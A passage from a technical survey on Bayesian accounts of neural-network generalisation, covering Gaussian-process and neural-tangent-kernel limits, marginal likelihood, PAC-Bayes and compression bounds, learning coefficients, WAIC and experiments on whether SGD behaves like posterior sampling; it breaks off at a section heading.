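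### Why very wide networks become Gaussian processes

Consider a network with one hidden layer of N units and random weights:

f(x) = (1/√N) Σⱼ aⱼ φ(hⱼ · x)

Here φ is the activation function, hⱼ contains the incoming weights of unit j, and aⱼ is its outgoing weight, with mean zero and variance one. The N terms are independent and have the same distribution. By the central limit theorem, their scaled sum becomes Gaussian as N grows, and the same holds jointly for the outputs at any finite set of inputs. The limit is therefore a Gaussian process, with kernel

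k₀(x, x′) = E[φ(h · x) φ(h · x′)]

Radford Neal published this argument in the 1990s. Lee, Bahri and colleagues extended it to deep networks in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017), as did Alexander Matthews and co-authors in 2018. The inputs to each hidden layer become Gaussian in turn, so one can calculate each layer's kernel from the previous layer's. The formulas for m(x) and v(x) then give the exact posterior of an infinitely wide network for regression, without any training. Lee and colleagues used this to classify MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, and found that trained networks did better as they became wider and that the Gaussian process typically did better than the finite networks. Researchers also use the limit to estimate how often random weights produce a given function.

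For ReLU units, the kernel has a simple form. If the inputs have length one and the kernel is scaled so that k₀(x, x) = 1, then for two inputs at an angle θ

k₀ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π

The prior covariance between the network's outputs at two perpendicular inputs is 1/π, or 0.32. After one noise-free observation, the posterior variance at a perpendicular input is therefore 1 − 0.32² = 0.90. This variance equals the expected squared error only if the target is typical of the functions that random weights produce.

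### Gradient descent gives a different distribution

Training an infinitely wide network by gradient descent does not produce samples from this posterior. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, explain the difference. In a very wide network, each weight barely moves during training, so the network stays close to its first-order approximation around the starting weights. Its behaviour then depends on the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot and co-authors introduced in 2018:

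Θ(x, x′) = J(x) J(x′)ᵀ

Here J(x) is again the Jacobian. At infinite width, this kernel is the same for every random start and stays constant during training.

Write f₀ for the untrained network, X for the training inputs, and u for the weights that noise-free Gaussian process regression with kernel Θ would give the outcomes. Training to zero squared error produces

f(x) = uᵀy + (f₀(x) − uᵀf₀(X))

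The first term is the same for every member of an ensemble. The bracketed term depends on each member's starting weights, and its variance is the ensemble's spread. He et al. note that the ensemble's distribution is not the posterior of any Gaussian process unless k₀ and Θ are proportional, which they generally are not. The starting function has kernel k₀, while training follows Θ, which also includes a contribution from the weights before the last layer.

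The bracket is the error that the weights u would make if f₀ were the target. The spread of an infinitely wide ensemble is the variance of this error, so it equals the expected squared error of the ensemble's average prediction for a target drawn from k₀, by the same formula as in the wrong-kernel example. A predictor based on k₀ would have a lower expected error. In the ReLU example, the spread at the perpendicular input is 0.92, slightly above the posterior variance of 0.90.

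He and colleagues add a random function to each ensemble member and keep it fixed during training. The function has covariance Θ − k₀, so each member starts as a draw from a Gaussian process with kernel Θ. At infinite width, the trained members are exact samples from the corresponding posterior. Training only the last layer of an ordinary network would instead give samples from the posterior for k₀, but the earlier layers would stay at their random initial values.

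He et al. prove that their ensembles make more conservative predictions than standard ones in this limit. In the ReLU example, the variance rises from 0.92 to 1.95 while the average prediction stays the same. The larger value is correct if the target resembles a draw from Θ, but about twice as large as it should be if the target resembles a draw from k₀. An exact posterior does not help to choose between these priors.

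### What the limit leaves out

In the infinite-width limit, neither k₀ nor Θ depends on the training data. A finite network can learn features, which means its hidden layers come to represent the properties of the input that matter for the task. Mingard, Rees and colleagues define feature learning as a change in the correlations between a layer's outputs for different inputs, and these correlations stay fixed at infinite width.

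This affects error estimates as well as accuracy. Suppose a photograph's correct label depends on the animal, not the background. A network that has learned this could remain confident when a familiar animal appears against an unfamiliar background. A fixed kernel that compares whole images would place the photograph far from the training data and give it a higher variance. That variance would be the same even if the training images had entirely different labels.

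Mingard and colleagues point out that infinite-width methods nevertheless often generalise about as well as trained finite networks and reproduce differences between architectures, such as the advantage of convolutional networks on images. They consider feature learning secondary to the question of why networks generalise at all. But two methods with similar average errors can make them at different inputs, so this similarity is weaker support for using the limit's variance at a particular input.

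The one-hidden-layer network also shows how a finite posterior can learn. With Gaussian outgoing weights and the hidden weights h held fixed, the output is a Gaussian process with kernel

k_h(x, x′) = (1/N) Σⱼ φ(hⱼ · x) φ(hⱼ · x′)

At finite width this kernel varies with h, so the posterior favours hidden weights whose kernels explain the outcomes well. The posterior variance of a finite network therefore depends on the outcomes, unlike v(x) for a fixed kernel. As N grows, almost every choice of h gives the same kernel, so this dependence disappears.

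A related kernel appears in the linearised Laplace approximation, which uses the Jacobian at the trained weights. *Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes* (2019) relates such Gaussian approximations to Gaussian process regression for networks of finite width. The kernel depends on the outcomes through the trained weights, but it is fixed once training ends.

### Results for finite width

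How much the kernel can adapt depends on the network's width relative to the amount of data. Several recent theories analyze the case where width and data grow together. *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks* (2025) studies Bayesian networks with one hidden layer whose width is proportional to the number of training examples. The hidden weights become correlated and the network develops features, yet its output is still a Gaussian process with the infinite-width kernel multiplied by a constant. For noise-free outcomes, this constant scales the variance equally at every input. It can correct the overall size of the error bars but cannot change which inputs appear most uncertain, so feature learning does not guarantee a better ranking of the network's errors.

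The *Lecture notes* (2026) on Gaussian processes and feature learning survey several ways to calculate finite-width effects. They cite a result that, in deep linear networks learning from a "teacher" network, feature learning affects the test error only at second and higher orders of the correction. Small corrections to the infinite-width limit may therefore miss much of the effect.

*Beyond NNGP* (2026) uses large-deviation theory, which describes how quickly the probability of a rare event falls as a system grows. Here the rare events are functions that a wide network with random weights would almost never produce. Training data can move the posterior towards such functions, where the Gaussian formula can be inaccurate because it describes typical draws from the prior. In numerical experiments, the theory accurately predicted non-Gaussian tails and systematic departures from the infinite-width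 predictions. Non-Gaussian tails are a particular problem for error bars, since a Gaussian variance may be a poor guide to the probability of a very large error.

Feature learning can have a larger effect when the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of weights. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) analyses this case for a network with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs. The labels come from a teacher network with the same architecture, so the model is well specified. An exact posterior therefore still gives the right expected error on average, even though the network is no longer a Gaussian process.

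## Theory: test error estimated or bounded from the posterior

Posterior variance estimates the error at a single input. A posterior can also give one figure for the average error over all inputs, using only the training data. This figure doesn't show which inputs have the most error. For example, an average regret of 0.1 nats (a nat is the unit of log loss under natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits) could come entirely from one input in ten. But it can help people choose between priors or architectures without setting data aside, and some of these figures are guarantees that hold even when the prior is wrong.

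### The marginal likelihood as a running forecast

The oldest candidate is the marginal likelihood p(D). By the chain rule of probability, its logarithm is a sum over the training examples:

log p(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, first i − 1 examples)

Each term is the log score of the posterior predictive on an example not yet used to update the posterior. The sum is the total score of a forecaster who predicts the training labels one at a time and updates the posterior after each. Reordering the examples changes the terms but not the total. If the late forecasts score well, forecasts for new inputs probably will too, which is why people use the marginal likelihood in place of a test set.

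However, log p(D) weights the first forecasts as heavily as the last. Suppose outcomes are Gaussian with variance 1 around an unknown mean of a few units, and the prior on that mean is a Gaussian centered at zero. Raising the prior's standard deviation from 10 to 100 lowers log p(D) by about 2.3 nats, and nearly all of that drop comes from the first outcome. After a few outcomes, the two posteriors make almost identical predictions.

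In a network, this cost arises in every direction of weight space that the data constrain. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give the Laplace approximation to the marginal likelihood, which in the notation used earlier is

log p(D) ≈ −L(w*) − ½ Σⱼ log(hⱼ/α)

The hⱼ are the curvatures of the training loss L along its principal directions, and α is again the prior precision. A direction with a curvature of 100α adds a penalty of ½ log 100, or 2.3 nats. The sum is called the Occam factor because it lowers the score of models that need finely tuned weights.

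Smith and Le tested the idea on logistic regression with 800 MNIST images of zeros and ones. Random guessing gives these labels a log probability of −800 log 2, about −555 nats. When the labels were random, the model's log marginal likelihood was below this value at every strength of weight decay, even where the model had memorised all 800 labels. With the true labels, it was above this value over a range of strengths and peaked at the strength with the lowest test loss. For deep networks, they offered only qualitative support because they could not compute the curvatures of millions of weights.

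### Why it can rank models wrongly

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) argue in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* that the marginal likelihood measures how well the prior explains the data, whereas users want to know how well the posterior will predict. In one example, the target is a sum of sine and cosine waves up to order 9, with coefficients that shrink quickly as the order rises. They drew 100 noisy points from it and compared a model with waves up to order 3 to one with waves up to order 9, using the same broad prior on every coefficient in both. The order-9 model fitted the target much better and predicted new points better once it had seen about 50. But its log marginal likelihood was only 28.9, against 53.8 for the order-3 model, because its early predictions were so poor. The marginal likelihood would have kept ranking the order-3 model higher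 until there were 297 points.

When Lotfi and colleagues gave the order-9 model a prior that matched the true sizes of the coefficients, it did well at every sample size. The low score therefore accurately reflected the quality of the original prior but was misleading about the trained model. They propose a conditional marginal likelihood, which drops the early terms of the sum. With the first 85 points used only for training, the order-9 model scored 28.9 on this measure and the order-3 model scored 11.45.

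They also ranked 25 image-classification architectures on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, using the Laplace approximation to estimate the marginal likelihood. At a prior precision of 100, architectures with a higher marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate. At precisions of 0.1 and 0.001, the correlation was negative, although the precision barely affected the accuracies. Tuning a single precision for all layers restored a positive correlation across the whole set, but not among the plain convolutional networks.

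Maximising the marginal likelihood can also make error bars too narrow. Lotfi and colleagues generated data from Gaussian processes with a length scale of 4, then used this method to estimate the length scale. The estimates were too long on average, especially with fewer than 20 points, and an overlong length scale makes the posterior variance too small. They also used a small neural network as the mean of a Gaussian process prior and trained it by the same method. The resulting model overfitted the data and made confident, poor predictions outside the training region.

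Part of the failure on CIFAR-100 may come from the Laplace approximation. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* gives an example with outcomes distributed around sin(w) and a uniform prior on w. Widening the prior adds solutions, one per period of the sine, so the true marginal likelihood stays roughly constant. The Laplace approximation includes only one solution, so its estimate falls as the prior widens. Variational inference gives a lower bound on log p(D) instead, but *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) judged the bounds that scale to deep networks too loose for choosing between models. *Noether's razor* (2024) reports success with a richer family of approximate posteriors. Researchers also still use the Laplace estimate to set the prior precision, as in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*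 (2026).

Defenders of the marginal likelihood point to its record, especially in choosing Gaussian process kernels, where Lotfi and colleagues agree that it often beats cross-validation. It also has gradients with respect to thousands of settings at once, so it can be used where a search on held-out data would be infeasible. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) adds that, through PAC-Bayes theory, a high marginal likelihood implies a guarantee on new data, and says the debate is far from concluded.

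The essay *On Bayesian Model Selection* points out that the conditional marginal likelihood is closely related to cross-validation, and that validation loss tracked test performance better in the image experiments of Lotfi and colleagues. In the essay's simulation, a linear regression with 64 features and three candidate priors, the marginal likelihood did not identify the best model. The conditional version, with half the data used for conditioning, identified it only after four-fifths of the data had arrived. Anyone who has enough data for a validation set therefore has little reason to use either quantity as an estimate of test error. Both also score predictions averaged over a posterior, while most people deploy a single trained network.

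### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A PAC-Bayes bound is a ceiling on average error that holds with high probability over the choice of training sample. David McAllester's bound of 1999 reads

E_q[R(w)] ≤ E_q[R_D(w)] + √((KL(q ‖ p) + log(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1))

R(w) is the expected loss of weights w on new inputs, and R_D(w) is their average loss on the n training examples. p is a prior over weights, q is any distribution over weights, and E_q averages over draws from q. The bound fails for at most a fraction δ of training sets. With 50,000 examples, a divergence of 5,000 nats and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.224, so the average error on new inputs is at most 22.4 percentage points above the average training error.

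The bound assumes a loss between 0 and 1, examples drawn independently from the same distribution as the new inputs, and a prior chosen before seeing the data. The target need not resemble a draw from the prior. A bad prior makes the divergence large and the bound high, but the bound still holds. Posterior variance, by contrast, can misstate the error when the prior is bad, as the wrong-kernel examples showed.

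The left side of the bound is the average loss of networks drawn at random from q. Under squared error, the loss of the averaged prediction is no higher than this average, so the bound also applies to it. The bound does not apply to a single trained network unless q places all its probability on that network.

Pascal Germain and co-authors showed in 2016 that, if the log loss is bounded, the upper bound on test loss for draws from the Bayesian posterior falls as the marginal likelihood rises. Lotfi and colleagues reply that this guarantee covers only a model fixed in advance. Someone who picks the best of k models can restore the guarantee by adding log k to the bound's divergence term, an increase of only 6.9 nats for a thousand models. Tuning a continuous setting by gradient descent searches infinitely many models, so this correction no longer works.

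### A bound built from the marginal likelihood

Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, derive a bound for functions instead of weights. Let P(D) be the prior probability that a randomly drawn function labels all n training examples correctly, and let ε be the probability that a function misclassifies a new input. With probability at least 1 − δ over training samples, a share of at least 1 − γ of the posterior satisfies

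−ln(1 − ε) < (ln(1/P(D)) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)) / (n − 1)

For example, if n = 10,000, P(D) = e⁻²⁰⁰⁰ and δ = γ = 0.01, the right side is about 0.202, so ε is below 18.3%. The theorem covers two-class problems with noise-free labels that some functions in the prior reproduce. It applies to nearly every individual draw from the posterior over functions that fit the training data perfectly. It would therefore cover a deployed network if ordinary training amounted to such a draw. Valle-Pérez and Louis support this assumption with experiments but do not prove it.

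The running forecast explains why this ceiling should follow the true error. P(D) is the marginal likelihood, so ln(1/P(D)) divided by n is roughly the average log loss of the one-step forecasts, including the early, inaccurate ones. Suppose the error falls in proportion to n⁻ʳ, with r between 0 and 1. The average loss over all n forecasts is then about 1/(1 − r) times the current error, provided the forecaster's probability of error does not vary too much between cases. The ceiling is about 1.4 times the error if r = 0.3 and twice the error if r = 0.5.

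Valle-Pérez and Louis ran more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image datasets, each reduced to two classes. They trained each network to zero training error and compared its test error with the bound. The bound rose with the share of corrupted labels, ranked the datasets correctly by test error given enough examples, and fell at nearly the same rate as the test error as sample size grew. On one dataset of handwritten characters, it also reproduced the finding that average pooling beat max pooling and that both beat no pooling.

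The reported values are less certain than the theorem and are not strict guarantees, because Valle-Pérez and Louis computed P(D) from the infinite-width Gaussian process with a further approximation whose error they could not bound. The calculation takes time proportional to n³, which limits it to about 100,000 examples. Because of the logarithm on the left side of the inequality, the error bound is always below 100%, so for two classes it should be compared with the 50% error of guessing.

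The bound also does not depend on how the network was trained. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) describes networks trained on an additional "attack set" of examples, designed to make them generalise worse while still fitting the original data. The attack set changes the test error but not P(D) for the original data, so the bound stays the same.

### Compression bounds, up to language models

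A different choice of q gives a guarantee for one particular network. Suppose someone can write a trained network down in b bits, using a code fixed in advance. Giving each network a prior probability of 2⁻ᵇ leads to

R(w) ≤ R_D(w) + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

The bound is useless for a network with a million 32-bit weights, because with 50,000 examples the square root term is about 15. If the network fits into 8,000 bits (one kilobyte), the term is 0.24.

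Lotfi and another group of co-authors pursued this in 2022. They trained networks within a random low-dimensional subspace of the weights and rounded the coordinates to a few values. In a second version they used part of the training data to choose the prior and computed the bound on the rest. For language models they compressed a GPT-2 with 124 million weights, and mixed its predictions with a uniform distribution to keep the log loss bounded. Their main bounds are set here beside rough figures for ordinary, uncompressed networks:

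| Task and measure | Bound | Uncompressed network | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, error, prior fixed in advance | 58.2% | Below 10% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, error, prior from part of the data | 16.6% | Below 10% | 90% |
| ImageNet, error, prior fixed in advance | 93.5% | About 25% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet, error, prior from part of the data | 40.9% | About 25% | 99.9% |
| GPT-2, bits per token | 12.1 | About 4 | 15.6 |

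The GPT-2 bound shows that the compressed model learned something that carries over to new documents, but the bound allows a loss three times that of a normally trained model. Later work by the group treats tokens instead of documents as the data points and gives bounds for models with up to 70 billion weights. Those bounds apply to predicting the next token after contexts from the training text, so they don't cover new kinds of prompt.

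Each of these guarantees applies to the compressed network, which usually performs worse than the original. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge in their work on the marginal likelihood that steps that tighten such bounds tend to harm generalisation, while adding weights tends to improve generalisation but loosen the bounds. A test set gives a much tighter guarantee under the same assumption about where the inputs come from. If a network misclassifies 5% of 10,000 held-out images, its true error is below 6.3% with 95% confidence. Compression bounds are more useful for explaining why large networks generalise than for guaranteeing the accuracy of a particular one.

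### The learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory estimates the error instead of bounding it. Let K(w) be the regret of the function with weights w, averaged over inputs, and let V(ε) be the prior probability of weights with K(w) < ε. If the architecture can express the target, then for small ε, and ignoring logarithmic factors,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. It measures how quickly the set of good weights shrinks as the standard rises, so halving ε divides the prior probability by 2^λ.

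In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, K is quadratic around a single best point. The set K(w) < ε is an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. Networks have surfaces of equally good weights, which makes λ smaller. In the earlier example of a network with output w₁w₂x and target x, the good weights form a strip of width proportional to √ε around the curve w₁w₂ = 1, so λ is 1/2. An ordinary model with two weights would have λ = 1.

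The learning coefficient determines how fast the error falls. Divide p(D) by p₀(D), the probability of the data under the target. This ratio is roughly the prior average of exp(−nK(w)). Weights with K(w) far above 1/n contribute almost nothing to the average, so it is close to V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). Taking logarithms gives

−log p(D) ≈ −log p₀(D) + λ log n

The running-forecast identity implies that the expected regret on the next example is the increase in the last term, λ log(n + 1) − λ log n ≈ λ/n. With λ = 5,000 and n = 50,000, this is 0.1 nats, which means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the outcomes is about 10% lower than under the target.

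This figure is for the posterior predictive, averaged over inputs and training samples. A single draw from the posterior has a higher expected regret, (λ + ν)/n, where ν measures how much predictions differ between draws. The trained network is not in general a draw from the posterior, so the theory gives no figure for it.

The formula also holds only in the limit of large n, and deep networks may need a very large n to approach that limit. If a million-weight network had λ = d/2 = 500,000, the predicted regret at n = 50,000 would be 10 nats, although guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3 nats. The error curves in Valle-Pérez and Louis's experiments generally fell more slowly than 1/n, as one would expect if the networks had not reached the limit or could not express the target. λ does not measure the regret that remains when the architecture cannot express the target.

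### WAIC

Nobody knows λ for a practical network trained on real data. Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) gets around this by estimating the test loss directly from posterior samples:

WAIC = −(1/n) Σᵢ log E_w[p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)] + (1/n) Σᵢ Var_w[log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)]

E_w and Var_w are the mean and variance over the posterior. The first sum is the training loss of the averaged prediction, which underestimates the test loss because the posterior was fitted to these outcomes. The second sum corrects for this by adding, for each training example, the variance of the log probability that different functions give to the observed outcome. If this variance is large even after training on the example, the posterior is still sensitive to individual examples, and the training loss understates the test loss by more.

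If a posterior contains two equally probable functions that assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 to an observed outcome, the averaged prediction is 0.7, with a loss of 0.357 nats. The variance of the two log probabilities is 0.021. Adding it to the loss gives this example's contribution to the average, 0.378.

On average over training samples, WAIC differs from the test loss of the posterior predictive by a term that shrinks as 1/n². Under mild conditions this holds even if the architecture can't express the target, which is a clear advantage over λ/n. WAIC estimates loss rather than regret, so it includes the noise in the outcomes. This noise cancels when comparing two models on the same data, so the difference between their WAIC values estimates the difference in regret.

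The result requires samples from the true posterior. The DTU group's projected posterior leaves the linearised network's predictions on the training data unchanged, so the variance term is zero and WAIC equals the training loss. If the members of an ensemble all fit the training labels almost perfectly, the variance term is nearly zero. In both cases WAIC would be far too low, however much the functions disagree on other inputs.

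### Local learning coefficients

Edmund Lau and co-authors adapted the learning coefficient to a particular trained network in 2023. Their local learning coefficient restricts attention to the weights around the trained weights w*. Write ℓ(w) for the average training loss. The estimate is

λ̂ = (n / log n) (E[ℓ(w)] − ℓ(w*))

with the expectation over weights drawn with probability density proportional to

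exp(−(n / log n) ℓ(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖²)

The first term of the exponent makes low-loss weights more probable, and the second keeps the sample near w*, with a strength γ that the user chooses. To draw the weights, the user starts at w* and takes many small gradient steps on random batches, adding Gaussian noise to each. The estimate is the average rise in loss above its value at w* along this path, multiplied by n / log n.

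Simple examples show why this works. If the loss rises quadratically in some direction, the noise raises n ℓ(w) / log n by 1/2 on average, whatever the curvature. A direction where the loss rises with the fourth power of distance adds 1/4, and a flat direction adds nothing. Unlike the Laplace approximation, the estimate therefore does not rely on a quadratic approximation to the loss.

Researchers can check estimates of the learning coefficient on deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices without an activation function between them, because Miki Aoyagi derived the exact coefficients for these networks. Lau and co-authors obtained estimates close to the exact values for networks with up to 100 million weights. But the estimates depend on the step size and on γ, and they can be negative if w* is not at a minimum, because the sampler then finds weights with a lower loss. Rohan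 Hitchcock and Jesse Hoogland (2025) compared samplers on deep linear networks and found that the most accurate one adapts its step size separately for each weight. The estimates may be less accurate for transformers, whose true coefficients are unknown.

Other work from 2025 uses the coefficient mainly to measure complexity. Hoogland and co-authors tracked it while training small transformers and found that periods of change in the coefficient coincided with changes in the networks' internal structure and behaviour. Einar Urdshals and co-authors compressed the Pythia language models by rounding the weights and by other methods. Models with higher coefficients were harder to compress, and in some cases the relation was close to linear. This result connects the coefficient to the code length b in a compression bound, but λ̂ is still not a test error for the deployed network. Dividing λ̂ by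 n gives an expected regret only if the neighbourhood of w* contains weights that express the target, and that regret is for predictions averaged over a posterior confined to the neighbourhood.

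## Experiments: does ordinary training sample from the posterior?

Valle-Pérez and Louis's bound would cover a deployed network if training produced each function with about its posterior probability. The same assumption would largely settle the dispute over deep ensembles, because disagreement among an ensemble's members would then estimate expected regret. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the assumption by training the same network up to a million times and counting how often each function appeared. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard training method. It repeatedly takes a random batch of examples and moves the weights a small step to lower the loss on that batch.

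### Counting functions

Two separately trained networks almost never give identical numerical outputs, so counting functions requires a coarser definition of a function. Mingard and colleagues reduced each task to two classes and treated two networks as the same function if their labels matched on every input in a small, fixed test set, usually of 100 inputs. With 100 inputs, a function is a string of 100 zeros and ones, whether or not those labels are correct. In the main experiment, the networks learned to tell even from odd digits using 10,000 MNIST images.

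Each run started from new random weights and stopped after the first epoch in which the network classified every training example correctly. The share of runs that produced a given labelling estimates the probability that training produces it.

For the posterior, Mingard and colleagues assumed noise-free labels, so the likelihood is one if a function f reproduces all the training labels and zero otherwise. For the functions that fit, Bayes' rule becomes

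P(f | D) = P(f) / P(D)

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights produce f, and P(D) is the marginal likelihood. Sampling from this posterior by drawing random weights and keeping the settings that fit the data is impractical with 10,000 labels, because almost no draw would fit. Mingard and colleagues used the infinite-width Gaussian process instead. For networks trained with squared error, they drew outputs from its exact posterior and used the sign of each output as the label. For cross-entropy, the posterior has no exact formula, so they used expectation propagation, which approximates it with a Gaussian.

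### How closely the frequencies agree

The main comparison used a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each, trained with squared error. A million SGD runs and a million posterior draws had 913 labellings in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the runs and 99.96% of the draws. The same few tens of labellings made up 90% of each sample. The SGD and posterior estimates of a labelling's probability typically differed by less than a factor of ten.

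Some repetition is unsurprising, because any accurate classifier avoids nearly all of the 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label 100 inputs with two classes. If training and posterior sampling each picked labellings uniformly, the chance of even one match between the two samples would be about one in 10¹⁸. Suppose instead that a network misclassified each image independently with a probability of 1.88%, the average error of the SGD runs. It would label all 100 images correctly in 15% of runs, but accounting for 90% of runs would take more than 160,000 labellings. In the experiment, far fewer labellings accounted for that share, which means that errors were concentrated on a few difficult images and that SGD and the posterior tended to get the same ones wrong.

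Mingard and colleagues found that they could predict the probability of a labelling quite accurately by multiplying the error rates of the individual images. The agreement across 913 labellings therefore largely reflects agreement on how often each of a few difficult images is misclassified. This result is more modest than one might expect from 10³⁰ possible labellings, but it is relevant to estimating error because the disagreement between runs on an image depends on these rates.

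They repeated the comparison with other networks, data and variants of SGD. The table gives four of the results for squared error. A shared labelling is one that appeared in both samples.

| Network and data | Optimiser | Training runs with a shared labelling | Posterior draws with a shared labelling | Average error, trained / posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | SGD | 97.7% | 99.96% | 1.88% / 1.61% |
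| LSTM (a recurrent network), film reviews | Adadelta | 77.0% | 54.1% | 5.22% / 5.04% |
| Fully connected, radar data on the ionosphere | Adam | 99.8% | 43.1% | 4.59% / 5.41% |
| Fully connected, MNIST with 20% of training labels randomised | SGD | 24.3% | 99.3% | 13.4% / 5.80% |

On the ionosphere data, more than half of the posterior draws gave labellings that Adam never produced, so disagreement between Adam runs might understate the posterior uncertainty. With randomised labels, about three quarters of the SGD runs instead gave labellings missing from the posterior sample. Some of these mismatches come from limited sampling, especially for the LSTM, which Mingard and colleagues trained only 2,200 times with this loss.

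Agreement also improved as the training set grew. With 1,000 MNIST examples, the functions in the posterior sample accounted for only about 40% of runs with the optimiser Adagrad. Agreement was weaker when the data was noisy. This is a problem for anyone who wants error bars from repeated training, because there is more uncertainty to measure when data is scarce or noisy.

Repeated training can match the posterior closely and still give no useful warning of errors. A convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST with squared error produced the same labelling of 100 images in more than 99% of runs, and the posterior gave that labelling more than 99% probability. Average error was about 2% for both, so the labelling must have been wrong on two images, but neither repeated training nor the posterior showed appreciable uncertainty about them.

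The earlier theory implies that very wide networks trained by gradient descent follow the neural tangent kernel instead of the posterior. Mingard and colleagues also sampled functions from the distribution given by this kernel. On MNIST, the sampled labellings accounted for 77.5% of posterior draws but only 65.8% of SGD runs. SGD produced many functions that were absent from the kernel samples, perhaps because the theory assumes infinitely small steps.

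### Batch size and optimiser

The posterior doesn't depend on the optimiser, so differences between optimisers are departures from it. With cross-entropy loss and batches of 128 images, the average error on MNIST was 1.02% for RMSprop, 1.23% for Adadelta, 2.20% for Adam and 2.63% for Adagrad. For Adam, batches of 32 lowered the error to 1.13% and batches of 512 raised it to 2.67%, but quadrupling the learning rate at batch size 512 lowered it to 2.14%. With squared-error loss, larger batches reduced the error instead.

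Training for another 64 epochs after reaching zero training error lowered Adam's error to 1.73% and brought the frequencies closer to the posterior.

Mingard and colleagues call these effects second-order because labelling probabilities range over many orders of magnitude. This is reasonable for explaining why networks generalise at all, but a factor of five can matter for error bars. If 2% of posterior draws but 10% of training runs put an image in one class, the variance of the label is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.020 under the posterior and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 among the runs.

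### Limits of the comparison

Converting outputs to labels discards each network's confidence. A network that gives a class a probability of 0.51 counts as the same function as one that gives it 0.99, but their regret under log loss can differ greatly. The experiments therefore test whether training reproduces the posterior over predicted labels, while estimating regret under log loss also requires the networks' confidence.

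The test sets had to be small because the probability of a given labelling falls exponentially with the number of test inputs. Doubling the test set roughly squares the number of runs needed for a similar result. For the same reason, the comparison covers only labellings that come up often. The Gaussian process indicates that labellings with many errors have extremely low posterior probability, but Mingard and colleagues could only conjecture that SGD follows the same pattern for them. Anyone concerned with rare, severe failures would need to know whether it does.

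Another weakness of the cross-entropy results is that expectation propagation tends to underestimate probabilities. Mingard and colleagues therefore multiplied its estimates by a constant so that the probabilities of the functions they found added up to one. The constant was 3.59 for the fully connected network on MNIST, 97 for the ionosphere data and 115,000 for the LSTM. In those cases, only the relative probabilities of different functions provide evidence of agreement.

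Mingard and colleagues also tested a case where they could sample weights directly, without the Gaussian process. A network with two hidden layers of 40 units learned functions of seven binary inputs from 32 of the 128 possible examples. They drew random weights 10¹⁰ times and kept the settings that fitted all 32. SGD's probability of finding a given function was similar in size to that function's frequency among the settings they kept, although cross-entropy training roughly doubled the probability of the most likely functions. Expectation propagation did badly on the more complex targets. The agreement between SGD and sampling supports the main result at finite width, but only for targets that random weights produce fairly often, since sampling would otherwise have found too few settings that fit.

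### The volume argument

Mingard and colleagues offer a geometric argument for why an optimiser that follows gradients, such as SGD, would behave like random sampling. They divide the space of weights into regions, one for each function. The posterior probability of a function that fits the data is proportional to the volume of its region, weighted by the distribution from which random weights are drawn. The probability that SGD finds the function is the probability that training starts at a point that leads to that region. Training should usually reach larger regions from more starting points.

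The argument depends on the regions having very different sizes. If one is a million times larger than another, an optimiser that favours the smaller one by a factor of ten will still find the larger one far more often. But if one is only twice as large, the same optimiser will find the smaller one more often. This would explain the weak agreement with randomised labels, where the posterior favours low-error functions less strongly.

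Critics mostly accept this picture but dispute the word "Bayesian", which they think suggests more than the finding that SGD picks functions roughly in proportion to their volume. Defenders reply that the two descriptions are equivalent, because the distribution of starting weights serves as the prior and discarding every setting that misfits noise-free labels applies Bayes' rule. They concede that this depends on how training starts. For example, a network with all its weights initially at zero would not behave like a random sample.

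The Bayesian description makes a stronger claim about error than the geometric one. The geometric description uses volume to describe which functions training finds. Treating disagreement between runs as expected regret also assumes that the target resembles a typical draw from the same distribution. Counting runs cannot establish this. Defenders themselves mention a simple function with a small volume, which copies a binary number from input to output. A network trained to copy odd numbers does not reliably copy even ones. Every odd number ends in 1, so a network that always outputs 1 as the last digit can fit the training data. If every run learned this rule, the runs would agree and all be wrong on even numbers.

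Critics also wanted a statistical measure of fit, because a strong correlation shows that architecture matters but doesn't exclude a sizeable contribution from SGD. Defenders reply that SGD departs from the posterior by less than a factor of ten, which is tiny when the average labelling has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. This is a good argument about the main source of generalisation, but it doesn't rule out the optimiser effects described above.

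Researchers also disagree about harder tasks, and experiments with wide networks on easy tasks can't settle the dispute. Some critics expect SGD to diverge from an infinitely wide network with random weights (a Gaussian process), because SGD can learn features and the Gaussian process does not. Defenders answer that the Gaussian process is only a tool for measuring volumes, and that narrow networks may need features mainly to express the target.

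### Sampling around one optimum

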